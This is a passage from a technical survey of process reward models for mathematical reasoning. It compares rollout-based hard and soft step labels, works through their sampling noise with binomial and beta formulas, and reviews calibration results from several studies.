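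If a wrong step were labeled correct whenever a later step retracted the error, the label for step 2 would depend on what the model writes at step 3. A PRM guiding a search has to score step 2 before step 3 is written.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, argue that scoring each step works poorly on long solutions, including ones that correct themselves. They compared process and outcome reward models in two forms, one that gives only a score and one that first writes out its reasoning. The process model that writes out its reasoning learns to reject a solution at the first wrong step, so it never evaluates a later correction.

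A PRM is also more likely to wrongly reject longer solutions. If it wrongly rejects 2% of sound steps, and these errors are independent, it will reject a sound 10-step solution about 18% of the time and a sound 100-step solution about 87% of the time. Lee and colleagues show more generally that errors build up in this way as solutions get longer, and report that their experiments agree.

In mathematics, with human labels from PRM800K, process reward models that only give scores did better than the equivalent outcome models. Across 14 subjects, including law and medicine, the two performed about equally. Among models that write out their reasoning, the process version was not competitive, and the outcome version was the best of all four types.

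This is only indirect evidence about self-correction. A language model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, labeled the steps for the 14 subjects, so noisier labels may explain part of the difference from mathematics. Most of the candidate solutions came from ordinary chat models, which do not usually produce the long, self-correcting solutions of reasoning models. None of the labels came from rollouts, so the study does not test whether success rates would be better labels for such solutions.

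Rollout labels also miss recoveries if the pipeline cuts each solution after its first 0, as the Qwen team's does. When all eight rollouts fail after an error but the original solution later recovers, the cut removes the recovery, so the training data has no examples of a low score that should rise again. Keeping the later steps would provide such examples only if labels could return to 1, which the strict definition of correctness rules out.

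## How sampling noise enters each kind of label

A pipeline estimates each label from a handful of rollouts, and a second handful from the same step would often give a different number of successes. In a soft label, this sampling noise is random error that averages out over many steps. A hard label has random error too, but its cutoff also distorts the success rate in a way that averaging can't correct.

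### The error in a soft label

Each rollout from a step succeeds with probability r, independently of the others, so the number of successes k follows a binomial distribution:

P(k) = C(N, k) · r^k · (1 − r)^(N − k)

C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the N rollouts succeed. The soft label k/N averages r over many repetitions, so it is unbiased. Its variance is r(1 − r)/N, and its standard error is the square root of that.

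When the success rate r is 0.5, the standard error is 0.18 with eight rollouts and 0.125 with sixteen. Halving the error takes four times as many rollouts. A single soft label is therefore a rough estimate. Four successes out of eight give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.16 to 0.84.

The noise in individual soft labels partly averages out because a PRM learns from many steps at once. Suppose 100 steps look alike to the PRM and all have r = 0.5. With eight rollouts each, the average of their soft labels has a standard error of 0.018, and this average is the score that minimises the training loss. Fifty such steps with sixteen rollouts each would give the same precision. Real steps are never identical, so the averaging works only as far as the PRM can generalise from one step to another.

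### The error in a hard label

A hard label is 1 with probability P(k ≥ m). For the any-success rule, this is:

P(y = 1) = 1 − (1 − r)^N

The cutoff trades one kind of mistake for another. For example, a correct step that leaves a difficult problem might have a success rate of 0.3, while a wrong step that the completer sometimes repairs might have a success rate of 0.1.

| Rollouts (N) | Cutoff (m) | Sound step labelled wrong | Wrong step labelled correct |
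|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 6% | 57% |
| 8 | 2 | 26% | 19% |
| 8 | 3 | 55% | 4% |
| 8 | 4 | 81% | 0.5% |
| 16 | 1 | 0.3% | 81% |
| 16 | 2 | 3% | 49% |
| 16 | 3 | 10% | 21% |
| 16 | 4 | 25% | 7% |

With eight rollouts, no cutoff labels both sound and wrong steps well. Raising the cutoff m from 1 to 2 mislabels about 20 more of every 100 sound steps and 38 fewer of every 100 wrong ones. The higher cutoff makes fewer mistakes overall only if more than about a third of these steps are wrong. Wrong steps are usually a small minority of a training set, which favours m = 1, although their share is presumably higher among steps with low success rates.

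The errors also add up when a pipeline cuts each solution after the first 0. If a solution begins with five sound steps that each have a success rate of 0.3, the any-success rule labels at least one of them 0 about 26% of the time, or about 77% of the time with m = 2.

### Why a cutoff does not carry over

Sixteen rollouts allow a better compromise than eight, but only if the cutoff changes too. If it stays at m = 1, doubling the rollouts almost eliminates mistakes on the sound step but raises the mistake rate on the wrong step from 57% to 81%.

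One way to compare cutoffs is to find the success rate at which the label is a coin toss. For the any-success rule, it is:

r = 1 − 0.5^(1/N)

This gives 0.16 for four rollouts, 0.083 for eight, 0.042 for sixteen, and about 0.005 for the 128 that GenPRM uses for steps in its hardest problems. "Any success" is therefore a different standard at each N. To keep the coin-toss point at 0.16 when going from four rollouts to sixteen, a pipeline would have to raise the cutoff from one success to three.

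Keeping the same fraction doesn't quite keep the labels the same either. Two successes in eight and four in sixteen are both 25%, but the true success rate at which a step is equally likely to get either label is 0.20 for the first cutoff and 0.22 for the second. Labels also become more consistent on either side of that point as N grows. In the table, the two cutoffs reject the sound step about equally often, but four in sixteen accepts the wrong step 7% of the time, compared with 19% for two in eight.

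*Math-Shepherd* checked its any-success labels against 160 GSM8K steps labelled by hand. With a 70-billion-parameter LLaMA2 model as the completer, the labels were 86% accurate at N = 4 and became less accurate as N increased. The paper attributes the decline to false positives from extra rollouts, which the binomial formula would predict. With only 160 steps, the standard error of that 86% is nearly three points, so a small decline could also be chance.

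The accuracy may also be lower on new problems. The completer had been trained on an expanded version of the GSM8K training set, which was also the source of the 160 steps. When the team trained it without those questions, its labels fit the human labels markedly worse.

As N grew, soft labels kept moving closer to the human labels in cross-entropy, while hard labels did not. Part of this difference comes from how heavily cross-entropy penalizes wrong yes-or-no labels. The losses that Wang, Li and colleagues report for such labels work out to about 14 per wrong label. Their labels from a 13-billion-parameter completer were 15% wrong and had a loss of 2.05, and those from a rule-based method were 25% wrong and had a loss of 3.43. A soft label avoids most of this penalty if even one rollout agrees with the human label. If one of sixteen rollouts from a sound step succeeds, the soft label is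 0.0625, which is poor, but its cross-entropy is only 2.8.

The lower loss does not necessarily mean that soft labels are better at separating correct steps from incorrect ones. When the team trained PRMs on each kind of label, they found no substantial difference in performance, perhaps because the hard labels were already good enough.

### How far to trust a positive label

The any-success rule labels a step 1 whether one or all of its sixteen rollouts succeed. Li and colleagues show how to estimate how much less trustworthy the label is when only one succeeds. They call a step reliable if its true success rate is at least a threshold τ, then estimate the probability that the rate is below τ given the number of successes observed.

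The answer depends on how common different success rates are in the data. Li and colleagues describe this with a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two shape parameters, a and b. After k successes in N rollouts, the updated distribution for r is another beta distribution, with parameters a + k and b + N − k. The chance that the step is unreliable is the part of this distribution below τ:

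P(r < τ | k) = I_τ(a + k, b + N − k)

I_τ is the regularised incomplete beta function, which most statistics software can compute. Suppose every success rate is equally common at the start (a = b = 1), and the bar is 0.25. With sixteen rollouts, the formula gives:

| Successes out of 16 | Soft label | Chance that r is below 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0625 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.125 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.1875 | 0.65 |
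| 4 | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| 6 | 0.375 | 0.11 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 0.01 |

Success rates are unevenly distributed in the multimodal data that Li and colleagues used, with an average of 0.86 and no successes for 3.57% of steps. A beta distribution with a = 0.48 and b = 0.08 matches both figures closely. Under this starting distribution, the chance of an unreliable label is 0.97 for one success and 0.46 for four, so the choice of starting distribution changes little here.

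The same fitted distribution implies that about 1.8% of all steps have exactly one success. If so, raising the cutoff from 1 to 2 would increase the number of negative labels by about half. Such a large change to the rarer class may help explain why the multimodal study's scores fell at higher cutoffs.

The definition of an unreliable step concerns only its success rate, so an unreliable step may still be correct. For example, a sound first step in a very hard problem is unreliable by this definition.

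The formula also accounts for the number of rollouts, which soft labels leave out. One success in eight and two in sixteen both give a soft label of 0.125. If all values of r are equally likely before sampling, the chance that r is below 0.25 is 0.70 with the eight rollouts and 0.84 with the sixteen.

### Whether few rollouts favour hard labels

Li et al. and the Qwen team both attribute the weaker results of soft labels partly to having too few rollouts. But a hard label is computed from the same count, k, and rarely reveals k, so it cannot contain more information about r than the soft label does. If hard labels train a better PRM, the reason must be what the PRM is supposed to learn or how training handles the errors.

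Hard labels can still vary less from one set of rollouts to the next. For eight rollouts, the standard errors are:

| Success rate (r) | Soft label, standard error | Chance that the any-success label is 1 | Any-success label, standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.05 | 15% | 0.36 |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 57% | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 0.16 | 94% | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 99.6% | 0.06 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | over 99.99% | under 0.001 |

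The any-success label is less noisy than the soft label when the success rate is above about 0.36, and noisier when it is lower. The claim that few rollouts favour hard labels is therefore most plausible when wrong steps almost never lead to success and sound steps often do. The any-success rule then gives nearly every wrong step a 0 and every sound step a 1, even with eight rollouts. The average success rate in the multimodal data is 0.86, so most steps there probably have steady any-success labels.

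But the rule gets this steadiness by giving steps with success rates of 0.5 and 0.9 the same label. It would still do so with a thousand rollouts per step, when the soft labels would be very close to 0.5 and 0.9, so the choice between hard and soft labels is more about what the target should be than about noise.

Comparing hard and soft labels at several values of N would help show whether noise makes soft labels perform worse. If it does, soft labels should catch up with hard labels as N grows. On unfiltered data, the two kinds of label tied on ProcessBench with eight rollouts, while soft labels scored more than three points lower in the multimodal study with sixteen. This is evidence against the noise explanation, but it is weak because the studies differ in many other ways.

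Li and colleagues suggest that soft labels make the PRM fit the sampling noise. A model can do this by memorising individual labels, but in their experiments the PRM was trained on each solution only once. This limits memorisation but does not rule it out, because a training set can contain several solutions to the same problem.

### Reusing the next step's rollouts

AMCS makes soft labels more precise by running extra rollouts where the estimate is least certain. Sun and colleagues try to make them more precise without extra rollouts. k/N already has the lowest variance of any unbiased estimate from a step's own rollouts, so they take additional information from the next step.

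A step's success rate is the weighted average of the success rates after its possible next steps. If the solution's actual next step is a random draw from the same model, its k/N is also an unbiased estimate of the current step's success rate. Sun and colleagues therefore combine the two, in a method they call Compound Monte Carlo Sampling (ComMCS):

label = c · (k/N at this step) + (1 − c) · (k/N at the next step)

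The second estimate is noisier because the next step might be unusually good or bad. If v is the variance of the true success rates across possible next steps, the variance of the combined label works out as:

c² · r(1 − r)/N + (1 − c)² · [r(1 − r)/N + v(1 − 1/N)]

If every possible next step had the same success rate, v would be 0, and equal weights would halve the variance, as if the pipeline had run twice as many rollouts. The gain is usually smaller. With r = 0.5, N = 8 and a standard deviation of 0.2 among the next steps' success rates, the best weight is c = 0.68, and the label is about as precise as one from 12 rollouts. With a standard deviation of 0.33, the label is about as precise as one from 10 rollouts.

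Sun and colleagues also estimate that their eight rollouts give the precision of about 10. The estimate comes from a simulation that assumes the next steps' success rates follow a normal distribution, and it describes the variance of the labels, not the accuracy of the trained PRM.

In practice, v is unknown, so the team estimates it for each step using their PRM, which predicts a distribution over ranges of success rates instead of a single score. They then try several values of c and choose one that lowers the estimated variance. If none does, they keep the ordinary k/N.

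Borrowing from the next step means that a mistake there can lower the current step's label. In the four-step example, steps 2 and 3 have soft labels of 0.625 and 0.125, and with c = 0.68, the label for step 2 falls to 0.465. These effects cancel out over a fair sample of next steps, but if a pipeline kept mostly solutions with wrong answers, the labels would be too low on average.

Sun and colleagues tested PRMs trained with different weights on MATH-500. These are the Best-of-N accuracies for the PRM that started from the DeepSeek mathematics model, averaged over three random seeds:

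| Weight on the current step (c) | Best of 8 (%) | Best of 16 (%) | Best of 32 (%) | Best of 64 (%) | Best of 128 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary k/N) | 21.0 | 23.0 | 23.6 | 24.8 | 25.0 |
| 0.99 | 21.4 | 23.8 | 25.2 | 25.8 | 25.6 |
| 0.9 | 21.0 | 23.2 | 25.8 | 25.8 | 25.8 |
| Chosen by estimated variance | 21.4 | 24.4 | 25.8 | 26.2 | 26.6 |

The chosen weights scored best or tied for best in every column, beating ordinary k/N by 0.4 to 2.2 points. With the Qwen model, the change ranged from a loss of 0.2 points to a gain of 1.2. In beam search on MATH-500, ComMCS added 1.4 points with the Qwen model and 0.8 with the DeepSeek model.

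Lower variance may not have caused all of these gains. A weight of 0.99 reduces the variance by only about 2%, yet it raised Best-of-32 accuracy by 1.6 points, which is most of the full method's improvement. Some of the differences are therefore probably variation between training runs. When the team changed their assumption about the spread of the next steps' success rates, ComMCS still helped in most tests but lowered one score by 1.2 points. All of these PRMs were trained on estimated success rates, so the results do not show whether less noise would let soft labels overtake hard ones.

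### Softening labels near the first error

*SCAN* measured how often rollouts put a solution's first error in the wrong place. It ran eight rollouts per step on the 3,400 ProcessBench solutions with four completers, treated the first step from which no rollout succeeded as the error, and compared it with the human annotation. The reported noise ratio, apparently the share of solutions with the error in the wrong place, was 56.2% for Llama-3.1-8B and 51.8% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

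They also measured how often each completer solved each problem from the beginning, using 16 attempts. They call this success rate self-confidence, although it doesn't measure what the model believes. When the rollouts placed the error too early, the completer's self-confidence was usually low. With the Qwen model, errors placed too late were concentrated on problems it usually solved.

Among problems with high self-confidence, the label often came slightly after the true error, and longer delays were rarer. The binomial formula predicts this pattern. If the success rate stays at 0.1 after a mistake and each step gets eight rollouts, the first 0 will come at the mistaken step 43% of the time, one step late 25% of the time, and two steps late 14% of the time.

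SCAN uses these findings in two ways. First, it runs rollouts only on solutions with wrong answers, and only for problems with high self-confidence. If a sound step has a success rate of 0.75, eight rollouts will all fail only about once in 65,000 attempts, so such a step is very unlikely to score 0 by chance. SCAN adds solutions with right answers to these problems to the training set as fully correct, without rollouts. This saves a lot of computation, but any mistakes in those solutions receive positive labels.

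Second, SCAN uses soft labels near the first 0 and any-success labels earlier in the solution. The soft labels apply to that step and the two before it, where a late label is most likely to have missed the real mistake. The team also divides them by the completer's self-confidence, s:

y = min((k/N)/s, 1)

Suppose the completer solves the problem in the four-step example 75% of the time. The first 0 is at step 4, so step 1 keeps a label of 1 and steps 2 to 4 get soft labels. Dividing by 0.75 makes those soft labels 0.83, 0.17 and 0. Step 3 gets a low label, although the any-success rule would label it 1.

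Dividing by self-confidence resembles GenPRM's ratio, but SCAN's divisor for every step is the success rate at the start of the problem. SCAN estimates this rate from 64 or 128 solutions, so dividing by it adds much less noise than dividing by another estimate from eight rollouts. Even so, in a test with 30,000 training samples, the PRM did better when the estimate came from 128 solutions instead of 64.

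The team reports that SCAN reduces the noise ratio from 56.2% to 19.1% for the Llama model and from 51.8% to 29.4% for the Qwen model, but does not say how much of the reduction comes from leaving out hard problems and how much from the new labels. Leaving out hard problems probably accounts for a good part of it, since a soft label doesn't mark a definite error position.

A SCAN PRM trained on 101,000 samples from a completer with only 1.5 billion parameters scored 56.8 on ProcessBench, about the same as a PRM trained on PRM800K (56.5). Adding samples from two other completers raised the score to 59.1. In a more controlled comparison, the team applied consensus filtering to 100,000 samples, with the reasoning model QwQ-32B as the judge. The PRM scored 60.8 with SCAN's labels and 52.5 without them, and Best-of-8 accuracy was 70.3% with them and 69.0% without.

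The team also varied how many of the steps before the first 0 received soft labels. Using soft labels for two steps worked better than using hard labels throughout or soft labels for every step. This suggests that neither kind of label is best throughout a solution, at least for this data. But the team compared these settings on the same benchmarks they used for their main results, so the advantage of two steps may be partly luck.

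SCAN's PRMs still raise many false alarms on hard problems. The better of the two approved only 47.8% of error-free OlympiadBench solutions, while the PRM trained on human labels approved 87.3%. SCAN's training data comes mostly from problems that the completers could usually solve, so it may contain too few sound steps with low success rates.

### Letting the PRM correct its labels

The noise-aware training of Xie and colleagues first uses a language model to remove successes that came from correcting a step. A PRM then replaces labels that differ too much from its own scores. The permitted difference is 0.3 in the first round, 0.2 in the second and 0.1 in the third. The training data has about a million steps, with eight rollouts per step.

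Replacing labels with the PRM's own scores can reduce sampling noise because the PRM has learned from many similar steps. If a completer usually succeeds after a certain kind of step but fails eight times after one such step, the PRM will probably still score that step highly. Replacement cannot correct a mistake that most of the labels share. If the completer nearly always repairs a certain kind of error, the PRM will learn to score that error highly, and its scores will agree with the wrong labels.

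Xie and colleagues say that when the PRM and a label disagree strongly, the label is more likely to be wrong than the PRM, because the first stage leaves little noise. Their own check makes this doubtful, since the corrected labels matched human labels on only 69.3% of steps in part of the PRM800K test set, with the same completer and judge they used for the training data. They also report that rollout labels match human labels poorly however many rollouts are used, which suggests that much of the error is not sampling noise.

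The PRM nevertheless improved over the three rounds. Most of the gain came from finding mistakes:

| ProcessBench part | Faulty solutions, before (%) | Faulty solutions, after (%) | Error-free solutions, before (%) | Error-free solutions, after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 55.6 | 65.5 | 94.5 | 95.1 |
| MATH | 41.9 | 55.2 | 78.5 | 79.8 |
| OlympiadBench | 22.5 | 35.8 | 61.2 | 60.5 |
| Omni-MATH | 20.8 | 32.9 | 55.7 | 61.9 |

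Xie and colleagues designed this stage mainly to raise the labels of correct steps that had been scored too low. If the stage did this, the PRM should accept more error-free solutions, especially on hard problems. It accepted clearly more on Omni-MATH but slightly fewer on OlympiadBench, so the evidence for this explanation is mixed.

The average F1 scores for the two PRMs, 44.3 and 57.4, also overstate the improvement somewhat. F1 calculated from the accuracies in the table rises from about 47.0 before the three rounds to about 57.7 after them, a gain of roughly 11 points instead of 13. On Best-of-8 with solutions from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the three rounds raised average accuracy from 74.7% to 75.9%. Majority voting, which uses no PRM, reached 75.8%.

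## What the trained model's scores mean

A PRM is calibrated if its scores match how often some event happens. Among steps it scores around 0.7, for instance, the event should happen about 70% of the time. The event could be that the step is correct, that one rollout from it succeeds, or that at least m of N rollouts succeed. A PRM can be well calibrated for one of these events and badly calibrated for the others.

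### The score that minimises the loss

A PRM sees only the text of a prefix, and many prefixes in a large training set look alike to it. Suppose it gives a group of such prefixes the same score p, and their average label is ȳ. The average cross-entropy for the group is:

L = −[ȳ log p + (1 − ȳ) log(1 − p)]

The slope of this loss is (p − ȳ)/(p(1 − p)), which is zero only when p = ȳ. The score that minimizes the loss is therefore the average label, and minimizing squared error gives the same result.

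With soft labels, the average label is the average of k/N. Since k/N is an unbiased estimate of r, the ideal score is the expected success rate given the text:

p = E[r | text]

With hard labels, the ideal score is the expected probability that at least m of N rollouts succeed:

p = E[P(k ≥ m | r) | text]

Neither the soft-label score nor the any-success score is the probability that the step is correct. Suppose that, given the text, a step is 70% likely to be correct, and that the completer succeeds 30% of the time from a correct step and 10% of the time from a wrong one. The ideal soft-label score is then 0.24, the expected success rate. The ideal any-success score with eight rollouts is 0.83, the probability that at least one succeeds.

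The any-success score can come close to the probability of correctness if the completer often reaches the correct answer from a sound step and almost never from a wrong one. If the success rates in the same example were 0.5 for sound steps and 0 for wrong ones, the any-success score would be 0.697 and the soft-label score would be 0.35.

### How the any-success rule changes the scale

If the PRM can tell a step's exact success rate from the text, its ideal scores with eight rollouts are:

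| Success rate (r) | Soft label | Any success (m = 1) | Cutoff of 4 (m = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.34 | under 0.001 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.57 | 0.005 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.83 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.996 | 0.64 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | over 0.9999 | over 0.999 |

All three columns put the steps in the same order, but the any-success rule compresses success rates from 0.5 to 0.9 into a range of less than 0.004. But it spreads success rates of 0.05 and 0.2 much further apart than soft labels do.

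In principle, a user could convert an any-success score s back to a success rate with r = 1 − (1 − s)^(1/8). This works poorly for high scores. A score of 0.99 gives r = 0.44 and a score of 0.999 gives r = 0.58, but few PRMs are likely to be accurate enough to distinguish those two scores reliably.

A decision cutoff of 0.5 also means different things under the two schemes. A soft-label PRM's score falls below 0.5 when the completer is predicted to fail more often than it succeeds. An any-success PRM's score falls below 0.5 only when the success rate is under about 0.083. With m = 4, that rate is about 0.44.

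### When the success rate is uncertain

The order of the scores can change when the text leaves the success rate in doubt. Suppose prefix A clearly has a success rate of 0.3, while prefix B contains a calculation that the PRM cannot check and that is equally likely to be right or wrong. B has a success rate of 0.9 if the calculation is right and 0 if it is wrong.

| Prefix | Ideal soft-label score | Ideal any-success score (N = 8) |
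|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.94 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.50 |

Soft labels favour B and the any-success rule favours A. Which choice is better depends on how many continuations the model can write. If it can write only one, B is more likely to produce a correct answer. If it can write eight and a reliable checker picks the best, A succeeds 94% of the time and B only 50%, because extra attempts don't help B if the calculation is wrong.

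A single score also doesn't show how uncertain the estimate is. A soft-label score of 0.5 could mean that about half of all rollouts will succeed, or that the PRM's estimate of the success rate is very uncertain. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* introduces BetaPRM, which predicts a beta distribution over the success rate r instead of a single number. The model outputs the distribution's mean and its concentration, which is higher when the distribution is narrower. With a mean of 0.5, the chance of at least one success in eight rollouts is 0.89 at a concentration of 2, where every success rate is equally likely, and 0.994 at a concentration of 50.

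### When the size of a score matters

If a PRM only has to rank finished solutions by a single score, such as the last one, calibration is unnecessary, because any change that preserves the order of the scores leaves the ranking the same. When several step scores are combined first, such a change can alter the ranking. Suppose one solution has two steps with success rates of 0.5 and 0.5, and another has 0.9 and 0.2. Averaging the ideal soft-label scores ranks the second solution higher (0.55 against 0.50), while averaging the any-success scores ranks the first higher (0.996 against 0.92).

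Multiplying scores exaggerates such differences. If each of ten steps has a success rate of 0.8, the product of their scores is 0.11 with soft labels and almost exactly 1 with any-success labels. The any-success product looks more sensible for a sound solution, but mainly because all its scores are close to 1.

The decision to stop a search branch depends directly on the size of the score. To drop branches with less than a 20% chance of success, a user can apply a cutoff of 0.2 to calibrated soft-label scores. The same cutoff on any-success scores would keep every branch with a success rate above about 3%.

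The size also matters when the score decides how many solutions to sample. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the number needed for a probability C of at least one success is:

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p), rounded up

For C = 0.99 and a success rate of 0.2, the formula gives 21 attempts. If the user instead enters the any-success score of 0.83, the formula gives three, and three attempts have only a 49% chance of producing at least one success. The any-success score is the probability of at least one success in a batch of eight attempts, so the user should have drawn three batches.

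In reinforcement learning, the scores determine which improvements earn the most reward. Suppose the reward for a step is the change in score. A step that raises the success rate from 0.05 to 0.2 earns 0.15 with soft labels and about 0.5 with any-success labels. A step that raises it from 0.5 to 0.9 earns 0.4 with soft labels and less than 0.004 with any-success labels. Soft labels therefore reward a model for becoming reliable, whereas any-success labels mostly reward it for making a solution possible.

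### Measuring overestimation

In *Know What You Don't Know*, Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) tested whether PRM scores match success rates on MATH500 and the 60 problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a difficult American school competition. Six language models wrote solutions, and each model ran eight rollouts from every prefix of its own solutions. The team subtracted the share of successful rollouts from the PRM's score, so a positive difference meant the PRM had overestimated the success rate.

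They summarised the differences in several ways, including expected calibration error (ECE). To calculate it, they grouped steps with similar scores and measured the gap between the average score and the average success rate in each group. ECE is the average gap, with larger groups counting for more. These are the results for their main PRM before and after their correction:

| Model writing the solutions | MATH500, before | MATH500, after | AIME, before | AIME, after |
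|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.279 | 0.094 | 0.236 | 0.004 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.237 | 0.152 | 0.284 | 0.078 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 0.155 | 0.141 | 0.401 | 0.087 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.098 | 0.086 | 0.355 | 0.098 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 0.131 | 0.091 | 0.476 | 0.076 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 0.110 | 0.086 | 0.508 | 0.069 |

Most of the error was overestimation, which Park and colleagues say is worse for weaker models and harder problems. The table supports the claim about harder problems for every model except the smallest. The claim about weaker models holds on MATH500, but on AIME the smallest model has the lowest ECE. Its corrected ECE of 0.004 on AIME is less impressive than it looks, because the model solves only 0.4% of the problems and a PRM could get an ECE close to zero by giving every step a score near 0.

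The labels probably explain part of the overestimation. Zhang and colleagues trained the main PRM, their released 7-billion-parameter model, on any-success labels after consensus filtering. These labels are meant to record whether a step is correct. If a sound first step in an AIME problem has a success rate of 0.05, a score near 1 is right for this PRM, but Park and colleagues would count it as an overestimate of about 0.95. Their measurements show that its scores predict the chance of success poorly, but not that the PRM is overconfident about correctness.

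### Correcting the scores with quantile regression

Park and colleagues fine-tuned the PRM to predict success rates directly. They used 500 problems from the MATH training set, with eight solutions per problem and eight rollouts per prefix. For each prefix, the modified PRM outputs the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles of the success rate. The 10% quantile is a cautious estimate that the observed rate should exceed about 90% of the time.

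For a quantile β, prediction q and observed rate y, the loss is:

β · max(0, y − q) + (1 − β) · max(0, q − y)

At β = 0.1, the loss for an overestimate is nine times the loss for an underestimate of the same size, so training pushes the prediction down.

The team also tried three standard corrections, including temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw outputs by a constant. All three adjust a score based on the score alone, so two steps with the same score always get the same correction. They helped when a PRM's scores were consistently too high but generally failed on AIME. Fine-tuning did better, presumably because the PRM could learn from the text that a score of 0.9 means something different in an AIME problem than in other problems.

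The team then used the 10% quantile in the formula for the number of samples, with C = 0.99 and a limit of 64. The original PRM still chose among the solutions. These are the results on MATH500:

| Model | One sample (%) | 64 samples (%) | Adaptive, original scores (%) | Adaptive, corrected scores (%) | Average samples with corrected scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 22.6 | 47.6 | 22.8 | 46.2 | 41 |
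| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.6 | 64.4 | 46.7 | 62.2 | 23 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 69.7 | 76.6 | 69.7 | 75.4 | 16 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 79.9 | 85.4 | 79.9 | 83.7 | 15 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 67.3 | 82.4 | 67.3 | 80.4 | 22 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 75.6 | 86.4 | 75.7 | 85.7 | 20 |

With the corrected scores, accuracy was 0.7 to 2.2 points lower than with 64 samples, and the method used between a quarter and two-thirds as much compute. The original scores were so high that the formula allotted only about one sample per problem. The method is an unusually hard test for the original PRM because it sets the number of samples before the model has written any steps.

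The benefit of correction was less clear with the PRM from *Math-Shepherd*. Correcting its scores increased the number of samples Qwen-2.5-7B used per problem from about five to nearly seven, while accuracy fell from 84.4% to 83.5%. On AIME, sampling based on the main PRM's corrected scores used at least 91% of the maximum number of samples, so it saved very little.

The corrected PRM's estimates may also be more conservative than necessary, because it learns quantiles of a noisy fraction. Even if the PRM could determine that a prefix's success rate is exactly 0.5, the 10% quantile of the fraction from eight rollouts would be only 0.25, so the formula would give 17 samples instead of seven. For any success rate below about 0.25, the chance that all eight rollouts fail is above 10%, so the 10% quantile is 0 and the prefix gets the maximum of 64 samples. Running more rollouts per prefix when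 collecting the calibration data would reduce this problem.

### Soft-label PRMs and a change of completer

Soft-label PRMs also overestimate when a weaker model finishes the solutions. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, split the error in a PRM's score into two parts:

score − r(new completer) = [score − r(old completer)] + [r(old completer) − r(new completer)]

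The first bracket is the PRM's error in predicting the success rate of the completer that produced its labels. The second is the change in success rate when another model completes the solution instead.

One PRM was trained on soft labels for problems with images. On new problems from one of the sources used in training, and with the original rollout labels, its errors were centred near zero, as the derivation predicts. The errors were much larger on geometry problems from a source left out of training. When a 2-billion-parameter model produced the rollouts, the PRM's scores were too high on average, especially on MathVision, which was not in the training data.

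In a broader test, InternVL3-8B wrote solutions to problems from four benchmarks and ran 16 rollouts from each prefix. The soft-label PRM had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.257, ranging from 0.148 on MathVista to 0.321 on MathVision. Most of the error again came from overestimating success rates. A PRM trained on success rates therefore does not necessarily estimate them accurately.

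Qiao and colleagues reduced the average ECE to 0.186 with a PRM that makes several predictions for each step. The PRM gives more weight to the predictions that best explain held-out rollout counts, then shifts weight towards the lower predictions. This shift makes sense when the new completer is weaker. If it is stronger, the original scores would tend to be too low, and lowering them further could increase the error.

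Changing the completer affects hard-label (any-success) scores unevenly. If a weaker completer lowers a step's success rate from 0.8 to 0.5, the correct soft-label score falls by 0.3, but the correct any-success score barely changes. If the rate falls from 0.2 to 0.05, the soft-label score should fall by 0.15 and the any-success score by about 0.5. Any-success scores should therefore transfer well between completers on easy steps and badly on hard ones. A score for correctness alone would need no adjustment, but a user could not use it to estimate how many samples a particular model needs.

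Recalibrating for each new completer is expensive. If solutions average 20 steps, the calibration set that Park and colleagues describe requires about 640,000 rollouts.

No published study appears to compare the calibration of hard-label and soft-label PRMs trained on the same data. The PRMs that Park and colleagues tested differ from Qiao and colleagues' PRM in problems and base models as well as labels, so their ECE figures can't be compared fairly. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) suggests one way to measure the difference, although it concerns general classifiers and disagreement between human annotators. It calibrates a model on hard labels, then measures how much closer the model could get to the soft labels if calibrated on them directly. A similar test for PRMs would need to check each model against success rates, any-success outcomes and human labels.

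### Better calibration and better choices

A better-calibrated PRM does not always choose better solutions. In Qiao and colleagues' tests, BetaPRM was less well calibrated than the ordinary soft-label PRM (average ECE of 0.286 against 0.257), but its Best-of-16 accuracy was slightly higher (55.7% against 55.0%). Park and colleagues found a clearer example in ReasonEval, a PRM that also looks for redundant steps. Its scores were fairly well calibrated from the start, but using it to choose among 64 solutions lowered the accuracy of Qwen-2.5-7B on MATH500 from 79.9% to 75.0%.

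BetaPRM's uncertainty estimates may still help save computation. Its sampling method stops when the best solution is clearly ahead and otherwise continues from a doubtful step. With InternVL2.5-8B, this used 17% to 34% fewer tokens than always generating 16 solutions, and accuracy rose by 1.1 to 1.3 points. With an ordinary soft-label PRM and uncertainty estimated from the score alone, the method used more tokens and was less accurate. BetaPRM was already better at choosing solutions, so the difference in accuracy may not come from better decisions about when to stop.

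BetaPRM accounts for sampling noise but still predicts the chance of success, and it judged steps less well than the any-success PRMs that Li and colleagues trained. On VisualProcessBench, it scored 60.97 with InternVL2.5-8B, about four points below the any-success PRM, and 62.91 with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, about three points below. The two studies share several authors and used the same training set. These results are further evidence that sampling noise is not the main reason soft labels do worse on this test.

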